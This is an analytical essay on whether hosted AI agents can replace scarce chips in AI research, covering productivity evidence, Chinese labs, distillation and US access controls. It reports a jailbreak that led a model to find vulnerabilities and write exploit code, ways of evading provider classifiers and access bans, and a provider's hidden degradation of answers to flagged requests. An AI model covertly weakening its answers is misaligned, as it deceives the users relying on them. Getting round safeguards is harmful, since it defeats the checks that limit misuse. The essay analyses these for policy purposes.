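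People are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, summarized by the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, software developers expected AI tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, but the tools made them take 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) gave such misjudgment as one reason an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was weak evidence. It also criticized the survey's small sample and the wording and lack of detail in its questions.

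Counting code avoids relying on self-assessment, but more code need not mean more useful research, especially if easier coding leads people to try ideas they would once have rejected. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarize an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold speedup for individual researchers. Kwa acknowledges that colleagues at METR disagree.

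Even an accurate survey would measure labor, not progress. If researchers did four times as much work on fixed hardware, then under the CES formula with α = 0.5, research would move 1.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and twice as fast at ρ = 0. With an α of about 0.7, which MiniMax's and Z.ai's budgets suggest, it would move only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

Stronger evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that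 faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Anthropic's hardware was not fixed, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI to less than half. One version of the argument uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both double, so does the pace. If only labor doubles, as it might for a recipient whose chips are capped, research speeds up by 46%.

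METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. The finding also concerns a company that keeps adding chips, so it is weak evidence about a recipient that cannot add them.

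### Cheap tests and large trial runs

Hosted agents can help more when their ideas are easy to check. An agent that rewrites a kernel can compare the new output with the old and time both versions in minutes. METR expects improvements to inference, the later stages of training and the way people prompt models to be similarly easy to check. New methods for the first stage of training are much harder to check, because a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before knowing whether they work on a frontier model. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find fewer of the possible improvements there, because deep thought matters more when feedback is slow and expensive.

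The speedrun trains a model from scratch, but the model is small enough that each test takes little compute. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs in May took an average of 1.4 GPU hours each. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million H800 hours, so a trial with 1% of that compute would take about 1.1 million, roughly 80 times the GPU hours Prime Intellect used for all 10,000 runs. MiniMax's research budget could pay for roughly 8,000 GPUs, and one such trial would occupy all of them for nearly six days. MiniMax could therefore run about 60 such trials a year if it did nothing else.

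The method that worked in the speedrun would be impossible with so few trials. Karpathy's agent rejected about 97% of the changes it tried, and the best models in Prime Intellect's test succeeded partly by repeating experiments and revisiting old failures. A recipient's agents would have to search mostly with small models and save the large trials for a few promising candidates.

Experiments on small models can be enough to discover important improvements. Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun in October 2024, cut training time there by 21%. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. But people rather than agents invented Muon, and someone still had to test it at large scale to learn that it worked there. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help more as scale increases, which suggests that a search confined to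 small models will also miss improvements.

Nobody yet knows how well the agents' own discoveries carry over to other models or larger scales. The speedrun's maintainer thought that their changes were less useful for other models than typical human contributions, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from the contest scale up. Some of the agents' success may also come from memory. When METR started agents from an older record, they applied improvements that people had made later, and Opus 4.7 explicitly labeled the ones it used as known. METR discarded those runs and found no sign of such recall in the runs it reported.

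Contests like this also supply the goal and an exact score. Researchers at a frontier company have to decide which problems are worth solving, often without a score to measure their success. METR warns that simplified tasks could therefore overstate how useful agents are. But its test measured agents working alone. A recipient with good researchers would give agents the tasks they do well and leave the rest to people, which should achieve more than either could alone.

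### Varying labor and compute separately

The tests so far vary the quality of labor but hold the hardware fixed, and estimating ρ requires varying the hardware too. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed an experiment that varies labor and compute separately. If similar teams worked on the same problem with different combinations of the two, researchers could measure how well one replaces the other instead of inferring it from wages and chip prices.

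Such an experiment would not need huge teams. In the CES formula, substitution depends on the ratio of labor to compute, so taking away nine tenths of a team's chips is as informative as giving it ten times the labor. With α = 0.5, a team that kept a tenth of its chips would work at 24% of its normal pace if ρ = −0.4 and at 32% if ρ = 0. Those results would be hard to tell apart because research outcomes vary so much. With a hundredth of the chips, the figures would be 4% and 10%, which would be much easier to distinguish.

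An experiment lasting only a few weeks would also probably make compute look more essential than it is in the long run, because researchers need time to adapt to a new mix of labor and compute. Testing large numbers of agents would cost less than testing large numbers of people. A speedrun with one, eight or 32 GPUs and different numbers of agents would be a modest start, although it would have the same problems of scale as the existing tests.

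No one seems to have published results from such an experiment. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, still listed how easily labor and compute can substitute for each other among the quantities that AI companies could help to measure. The closest thing in the speedrun tests is an informal comparison by METR, which gave its agents eight GPUs at first and 32 later. With more hardware, the agents waited less between experiments, spent money on inference about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious ideas. METR did not measure whether the agents found better ideas.

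## What AI developers short of chips say and do

Chinese AI developers are the closest existing example of a recipient that has too few chips and uses foreign agents. US export controls keep them from importing Nvidia's best chips, yet many of their engineers work with Claude. The example is imperfect because the same companies also rent chips abroad, train on the outputs of foreign models and run strong open-weight models at home, all of which affect how much hosted labor is worth to them.

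### Interviews at Chinese laboratories

In spring 2026, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert toured most of China's leading AI developers. His *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) describes visiting Alibaba's Beijing campus and then, within 36 hours, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.ai. He found "desperation" for Nvidia chips, which developers regarded as the standard for training. The shortage limited everyone's progress, and Lambert thought the companies would obviously buy more chips if they could.

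He also found that most developers were "Claude-pilled". Some researchers mentioned building with Chinese coding tools based on the Kimi or GLM models, but all of them mentioned building with Claude. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another visitor, describes technicians who used Claude Code to build their own models, including one who gave it instructions in English. Anthropic does not permit access from China, so much of this use is unauthorized.

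These developers therefore had some hosted labor and still named chips as their main shortage. This is evidence against the claim that the agents of early 2026 had made chips unimportant. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agents were useful, because a laboratory would want more chips whether its agents had transformed its research or spent all day waiting for experiments. More labor makes each chip more valuable. In the CES formula with α = 0.5, ten times the labor makes an extra unit of experimental compute worth 3.5 times as much at ρ = −0.4, 3.2 times as much at ρ = 0, and still 1.8 times as much at ρ = 0.61, the value implied by Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate.

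Interviews cannot separate these cases. Lambert met no comparable group of developers who worked without Claude, and he did not measure how much anyone used it or what they would have achieved without it. "Building with Claude" can mean anything from fixing a bug to handing over a whole series of experiments. The visits also took place before the release of Fable 5, which did far better in the speedrun than earlier models. Hosts also choose what to show visitors. A reader who said he worked at one of the laboratories commented that the rivalry between them was real and that people had probably hidden it from Lambert.

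Human labor was also plentiful, which lowers the value of adding more. Many core contributors were students. *ChinAI mood* (2026), by someone who traveled with Lambert, reports that they work as interns for a year or two with the same access to data and compute as full-time employees. A country with few AI researchers might gain more from hosted agents than these companies do, though it would have fewer people to direct them.

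Lambert found one shortage that agents could plausibly relieve, a shortage of good training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning. American developers buy these environments and have reportedly paid more than $10 million for a single one. Chinese developers considered the domestic suppliers poor, so their researchers spent a lot of time building environments themselves. This work is mostly programming and checking, and it takes little compute until training begins.

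### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by using it more efficiently. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

A developer short of chips could try to invent better methods faster than the leaders. Scarcity encourages this, and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute when training runs are small. DeepSeek, for example, devised a widely noted form of attention and a new reinforcement-learning algorithm. But Epoch AI notes that the leaders have excellent researchers too, and that even their junior researchers earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Hosted agents could reduce the leaders' advantage in talent, but not their advantages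 in testing and scale.

Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing one, but it can still take months. An academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The copy scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep making progress in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

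This helps explain why MiniMax and Z.ai still spend so heavily on experiments. A developer following others' work may know that an idea works without knowing which settings it needs or whether it will fit the developer's own system. Lambert describes building a leading model as meticulous work on data, architecture and reinforcement learning, in which a team sometimes has to set aside one person's brilliant idea because it does not fit with the rest. Agents can propose combinations of ideas and write the code, but the developer still has to train models to compare those combinations.

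The most promising option is to train on text that the leaders' models produce. Epoch AI guesses that this makes a developer's compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open American model built partly this way, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but other changes contributed to that result. Smaller models also gain less. When DeepSeek taught smaller models to imitate its R1, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science and the one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

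Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leading companies' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though it does not rule it out. It adds that the gap could widen because leading companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research. Access to agents hosted abroad weakens this argument, because a leading company then keeps its advantage in research labor only to the extent that it holds back its best models. However, it still has ten times as many chips for testing the agents' ideas.

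### Chips leased in other countries

Chinese developers have turned to computing power abroad to supplement their domestic chip supply. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained leading models in leased data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. The companies can then run the finished models in China on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

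Data-center staff told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many AI companies had settled on this compromise, which the industry calls "train abroad, run at home". Caijing's August 2026 article on the growing risks of the practice, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, reports that contracted data-center capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts, though Chinese companies are only some of the customers.

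The largest deals would provide enough computing power to train a large model. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). One deal gives Tencent access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each chip has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H800 and reaches the same share of that peak, the 6,000 chips could complete a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations in about three months. A run of that size would strain MiniMax's budget.

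Training abroad and running inference in China is the reverse of renting agents and keeping experiments at home. A developer that leases chips and also uses Claude has moved both its research labor and much of its experimental compute to other countries, so its progress is not evidence of what hosted agents would do for a recipient confined to domestic hardware. Leasing also makes the developer more dependent on other countries, because it has to stop its experiments if it loses the chips.

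In November 2026, Chinese AI companies tried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared tighter American rules, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A week later, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

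The leases are better evidence than the interviews that developers want more chips, because the companies committed money. But the leases do not show how developers would divide a budget between chips and agents if they could freely buy both. At Sol's August price, $3 billion would rent the 10,000 agents of the earlier example for about 40 years. Chinese companies cannot openly place such an order with an American provider, so their preference for chips partly reflects what they can buy.

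Companies cannot use compute leased abroad to train on Chinese users' private data, because that data is not allowed to leave China. DeepSeek is the main exception to the pattern of leasing abroad. It stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American ban and, according to Tom's Hardware, still trains inside China. This makes it a closer match than Alibaba or ByteDance for a recipient that relies on its own hardware.

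### Model outputs as training data

A hosted model can write a recipient's code and produce examples for training the recipient's own model. Developers loosely call training on those examples distillation. The term originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Providers don't reveal enough for outsiders to do that, so the student learns from the teacher's finished text.

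In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) judges DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, too small to have much effect on a new model. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. Lambert estimates that these two companies obtained 150–400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. For comparison, Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of such examples.

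He calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", which suits companies that have money but can't buy enough chips. They could generate the examples on their own GPUs but would rather use those for something else. However, distillation directly saves them little hardware. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's share is 130–325 billion tokens. Even at Sol's August output price for every token, that would have cost $2.6–6.5 million, or 2–5% of MiniMax's annual spending on research compute. Most of the benefit must come from the quality of the answers, which reflects the far larger sums Anthropic had already spent on research and training.

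Access of this kind could weaken the claim that a recipient cannot train the resulting models. If foreign outputs made training three times as efficient, a recipient with a tenth of the leader's training compute could do as well as if it had three tenths, at least in the skills the examples cover. Rented labor speeds up the leader as well, but a leader gains much less from the outputs of a model it already owns. Training on these outputs can therefore bring a follower closer to the leader, but the follower does not learn from them how to surpass it.

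The largest limit is reinforcement learning, in which a model has to practise on its own answers. Generating those answers takes up most of the compute in this stage. Another company's text can prepare the model for this practice but cannot replace it. Even in the preparation, Lambert notes, a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student model worse, and researchers have to run experiments to find out why. Cheap training data therefore creates some extra demand for compute, which the recipient is short of.

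Several writers think that outsiders exaggerate the importance of distilling frontier models. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that frontier outputs give a model a good start in reasoning but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to these outputs would be a temporary setback, and worst for independent companies, which lack the user data that ByteDance and Xiaomi have. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert points out that open-weight models have also become good enough to act as teachers. They even allow the original form of distillation, in which a student learns to match its teacher's full probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist versions of DeepSeek's own model and then distilling more than ten of them into a single student this way, which DeepSeek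 could not have done with Claude.

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how hard it is to attribute a model to any one of these practices. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Doina Chiacu of Reuters reported that he also said the company had used servers with GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Beijing calls American accusations of distillation groundless.

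If Kratsios is right, K3 relied partly on both foreign chips and the outputs of foreign models, so it is poor evidence of what a recipient could do with hosted labor and domestic hardware. Anthropic had released Fable only the month before, according to Fortune's *Anthropic, Fable, Moonshot K3 and AI's growing industrial distillation problem* (2026), and it was offline for more than two weeks of that time. Its outputs therefore probably came too late for anything except the last stages of K3's training.

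### What hosted agents add to open-weight models

A recipient that loses access to Claude keeps using agents, but with the best model it can run itself. The gain from access is therefore only the difference between Claude and that model.

The difference had become small for everyday programming by 2026. DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult tasks, including bug fixes, new features and work on GPU code, from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 as a test.

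| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning | 73% |
| Best model in the comparison | 80% |

On a test of 30 tasks, V4-Pro was one task behind Opus 4.5 and four behind the best model. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports a survey of 85 of the company's developers and researchers. Asked whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes and another 39% leaned that way, though respondents complained of trivial mistakes and misread instructions. Employees may be generous to their own company's product, but a Chinese executive at another company made a similar choice. Huang Dongxu, the technology chief of the database company PingCAP, said in KrASIA's *How do industry professionals in China view DeepSeek V4's strengths and limits?* that he was moving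 work to V4 from agents based on Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 because most of it did not need such strong coding ability.

K3 came closer still. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of web-interface programming and cost roughly 40% less, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena compares AI models, told Chan and O'Brien for *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* (2026) that Chinese models still lagged across the full range of abilities.

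Research is one of the areas where they lag. In the first-day results of Prime Intellect's speedrun test, K3 achieved about 60% of Fable 5's improvement, so a recipient that can already run K3 would gain only the other 40% from access to Fable. If its best alternative were V4-Pro, it would gain about 70% of Fable's improvement.

However, running K3 takes substantial hardware. Caijing reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. That is more than the combined memory of eight H200 GPUs, although one copy can serve many agents. Customers compete for the same machines. Demand for K3 was so high after its release that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

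The estimated gain from hosting is considerably smaller when hosted agents are compared with domestic agents rather than with no agents. In the earlier example of a company with capped chips, α = 0.7 and ρ = −0.4, hosted agents that raised research labor tenfold made research 65% faster than with no agents. Suppose the company could instead run open-weight agents that raised its labor fivefold and used 20% of its chips. Research would then already be 22% faster, and switching to the hosted agents would add about 35%. Freeing the chips would speed up research by 20%, and doubling the labor would then add another 12%.

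The freed chips may be worth less than that in China. The developers Lambert met spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference but wanted Nvidia's for training. If a company runs its agents on Huawei chips that it would not use for experiments, moving the agents abroad does not free the chips it is short of. In the example, only the 12% from additional labor would remain, plus any gain from the hosted agents choosing better experiments.

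## Access rules and proposed agreements

A country keeps the chips it has bought, but a provider can stop a hosted agent at any time. If scarce chips no longer prevent a recipient from using abundant research labor, the provider's control over access might limit that use instead. The US government used that control abruptly in June 2026, although it was worried about hacking, not AI research.

### The June 2026 cutoff

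On June 9, Anthropic released a model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners who defend important software. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

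After the government learned of the jailbreak, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on June 12. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Chow (2026) noted in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that no earlier export control had targeted specific AI models.

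The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect at once. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

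Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. In its tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If those results are right, the order withheld little that a foreign intelligence service could not get elsewhere, at least for this jailbreak.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, he allowed Mythos 5 for named organizations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but left the restrictions on Fable in place. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after about 18 days offline. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

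*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached conditions in a letter seen by Reuters. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to let officials test important models and their safeguards before release, share information about serious jailbreaks, and give government researchers staff time and computing power. None of these conditions restricts AI research by foreign customers.

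A government can evidently stop hosted labor everywhere within hours, which it cannot do with chips already in a foreign data center. Stopping only one country's use is harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, points out that people reach a model through many routes besides logging in. A company's internal tools, autonomous agents, and products that switch to the newest model by default may all call it automatically. An American firm with foreign staff could therefore breach the order without noticing. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that enforcing such distinctions quickly was nearly impossible for such a widely used product.

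The problem is difficult when a recipient passes for an ordinary customer, but smaller when the recipient is known. A government or laboratory that openly rents ten thousand agents has a contract and an account, and the provider can close that account without affecting anyone else. The June 26 letter took a similar approach by naming the organizations that could have access instead of trying to identify everyone who could not.

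### Rules about ownership

Anthropic had tried to deal with that case nine months earlier. Its terms already prohibited use from China and some other countries, but companies from those countries got around the ban through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the organizations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. For example, a Singapore company majority-owned by a Chinese company can no longer buy Claude.

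According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), Anthropic was the first major American AI company to publicly adopt such a rule, which could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Ownership is easier to check than nationality. A provider can examine a company's shareholders once, when it signs a contract, whereas the June directive required it to know who was behind every prompt.

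The ownership rule cannot stop a buyer who gives a false name, and it did not keep Claude out of Chinese laboratories. Lambert found Claude in use at nearly every developer he visited the following spring. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) describes a gray market in which "transfer stations" resell access through Taobao and Telegram for as little as a tenth of the list price. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

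Access rules probably limit the scale at which a developer can use hosted agents. A developer can equip a few hundred engineers through resellers, but it would struggle to run ten thousand agents for a year on accounts that Anthropic might close at any time. A state that wanted to build its research program on hosted agents would need the provider's consent.

### Whether access counts as an export

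The legal basis for the June directive is also uncertain. The Commerce Department had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers technology or source code. Its export-control bureau issued three opinions along these lines between 2009 and 2014, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website in June.

Someone who uses Fable from abroad sends and receives text but never sees the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release of the model's technology. The government might reply that access amounts to handing over the technology because users can train a rival model on the answers. But the regulations do not treat showing compiled software to a foreign national as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

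Another theory, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, would apply more directly to hosted research. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. An agent's contribution to the design of an advanced chip could qualify. A better training algorithm fits the theory less well, because the government abandoned a planned control on model parameters in May 2025, leaving no controlled item for the algorithm to help develop.

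An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted it. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers do not think the bureau has this power yet. For now, a provider's terms are a firmer basis for limiting hosted research than export law, but the provider can change them at any time.

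### What a provider can control

The simplest control is a cap on the labor a provider supplies, which the provider can enforce because it already counts tokens for billing. How much a cap slows the recipient depends on the substitution parameter, ρ. Suppose hosted agents have multiplied a recipient's research labor by ten and the provider cuts that multiple to five. With α = 0.5, research slows by 20% at ρ = −0.4, by 29% at ρ = 0 and by 41% at ρ = 0.61, the value from Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate. Rationing therefore has the most effect when labor easily replaces chips. Chip scarcity constrains the recipient least in that case, so control over access can partly take its place.

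A provider can infer little about a customer's purpose from the amount of use. Athanor's agents together used $1,074 of model calls in 104 hours, which would not stand out among the bills of ordinary software companies. A provider that wants to limit AI research in particular has to look at the content of the calls.

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to check requests and answers as they pass and block those that seem dangerous. It also searches past use for patterns of misuse, which is partly why it required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable. But a provider sees only what the recipient sends. A recipient can divide a project among several accounts, remove revealing names from its code and give its most sensitive questions to an open-weight model at home.

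With Fable 5, Anthropic went further and tried to stop the model from helping rivals develop AI. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. The Fable 5 *System Card* (2026) describes an additional classifier for "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples are systems for the first stage of training, software that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards.

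The restriction was originally hidden from users. The model still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version, according to the original text quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologized and made the intervention visible within two days of the release, after protests from critics and from researchers who usually side with it. The restriction remained, but Anthropic's apps now passed a flagged request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over.

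Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy, reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), is that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and interfere with fewer legitimate requests. A provider therefore has to choose between hiding the safeguard, which leaves customers unable to trust the answers, and disclosing it, which means refusing more legitimate requests.

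A recipient passed to Opus 4.8 would lose a good deal of capability. On the first day of Prime Intellect's speedrun test, Opus 4.8 made less than half as much progress as Fable 5. But the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than Opus, so a recipient with the hardware to run K3 would be better off using it than accepting the fallback, and the provider would no longer see any of the work. By refusing access, the provider can deny a recipient only the difference in capability between the best hosted model and the best one it can get elsewhere.

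### Ordinary software work and AI research

A classifier also has to distinguish frontier AI research from similar work. Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app and had trained his own models to rank search results, pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) that ordinary companies now train, adjust and host AI models, which only AI laboratories did a few years ago. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable had become worse at the firm's work on running models efficiently on GPUs. Anthropic replied in general terms that the classifiers were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

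Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every million requests come from rivals doing frontier research, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It would then flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct. Making it less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more rivals through. For cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms and blocked many requests that were probably harmless. The classifier it added after the Amazon report blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more routine coding and debugging.

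Classifiers can improve, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, reports fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch. Requests about AI research may be harder to classify. A dangerous cybersecurity request often looks dangerous by itself, but a change to a training program looks much the same whether the resulting model will recommend hotels or compete with Claude.

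Much of the work that would help a recipient most is also very different from Anthropic's examples. Chinese developers are short of good training environments, and building these is mostly ordinary programming. Athanor's agents cleaned data and adjusted the later stages of training for a small model. A recipient with few chips has to do most of its searching on small models, so its research looks like that of a university or a startup. Fable 5 came first in Prime Intellect's test in August by improving how a small language model trains, which suggests that the safeguards allowed some research of this kind.

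Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the restriction might make it nearly impossible for Chinese laboratories to speed up their own model development with Fable, according to The Next Web. He may be right about the largest and most recognizable tasks, such as building the software for a training run on thousands of GPUs, but he is less likely to be right about the many small experiments through which agents find better algorithms.

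The post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restrictions with a different comparison. Without them, Anthropic would have withheld Fable rather than release it unrestricted, and users would have had Opus for everything. A recipient is likewise better off with a restricted agent than with none. Every time a provider releases an agent on these terms, it gives recipients some research labor that it could have withheld.

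### What withdrawal can and cannot undo

As a last resort, the provider can withdraw the service, but the recipient keeps everything the agents have already produced. An algorithmic improvement can be a short piece of code, as the optimizer Muon is. If hosted agents have doubled the efficiency of the recipient's algorithms, the recipient's chips remain twice as productive after the provider closes the account.

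Withdrawing access also harms the recipient less as a model ages because, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, an agent soon finds most of the improvements it is able to find. If a provider cut off access after a year, the recipient would already have made the easiest discoveries. The provider could still withhold its next model, so its influence depends on continuing to release better ones.

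A short interruption matters even less. If the company with capped chips in the earlier example lost its hosted agents and switched to open-weight ones, its research would slow by about 26%. Over the 18 days that Fable was offline, the company would lose less than five days of progress.

The example assumes that the company has an open-weight model ready and can move chips to it quickly. A recipient without either would slow by 39%. One that had dismissed its researchers because the agents were cheaper would slow much more, and could not quickly rebuild its team.

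### The recipient's exposure and dependence

Recipients of hosted research also reveal their code, failed ideas and plans to a foreign company, and a competitor could use this information to avoid the same mistakes. Anthropic's terms and privacy controls limit how it may use customers' data, but it is also one of the leading AI developers. A laboratory that buys access through a reseller may also reveal its work to the reseller.

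Since June, the provider's government has also been involved. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity to US officials and to share its threat intelligence with them before publishing it. These promises concern attacks and misuse, not ordinary research. Still, a foreign ministry would have to rely on an American company to judge what counts as malicious, possibly during a dispute between its country and the United States.

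Secretly weakened answers would be worse for a recipient than open refusals. After a refusal, the recipient can quickly try another model, but a plausible but poor proposal uses up its scarce experimental compute. In Athanor, a typical training job and its evaluation occupied a server for about two hours, so an agent that proposed slightly worse jobs would repeatedly waste that time without causing any visible failure. Anthropic abandoned the practice within days, but it had shown that it could do it. A cautious recipient could send some of the same problems to a second model and compare the proposals, though this would take more labor and perhaps more experiments.

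Using several American providers protects a recipient against one company's failures or decisions, but not against US government restrictions, which can apply to all of them. While Fable was unavailable, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to secure its own AI. According to Froman, other countries must choose between American models that they could lose at any time and somewhat less capable domestic or open models, many of them Chinese.

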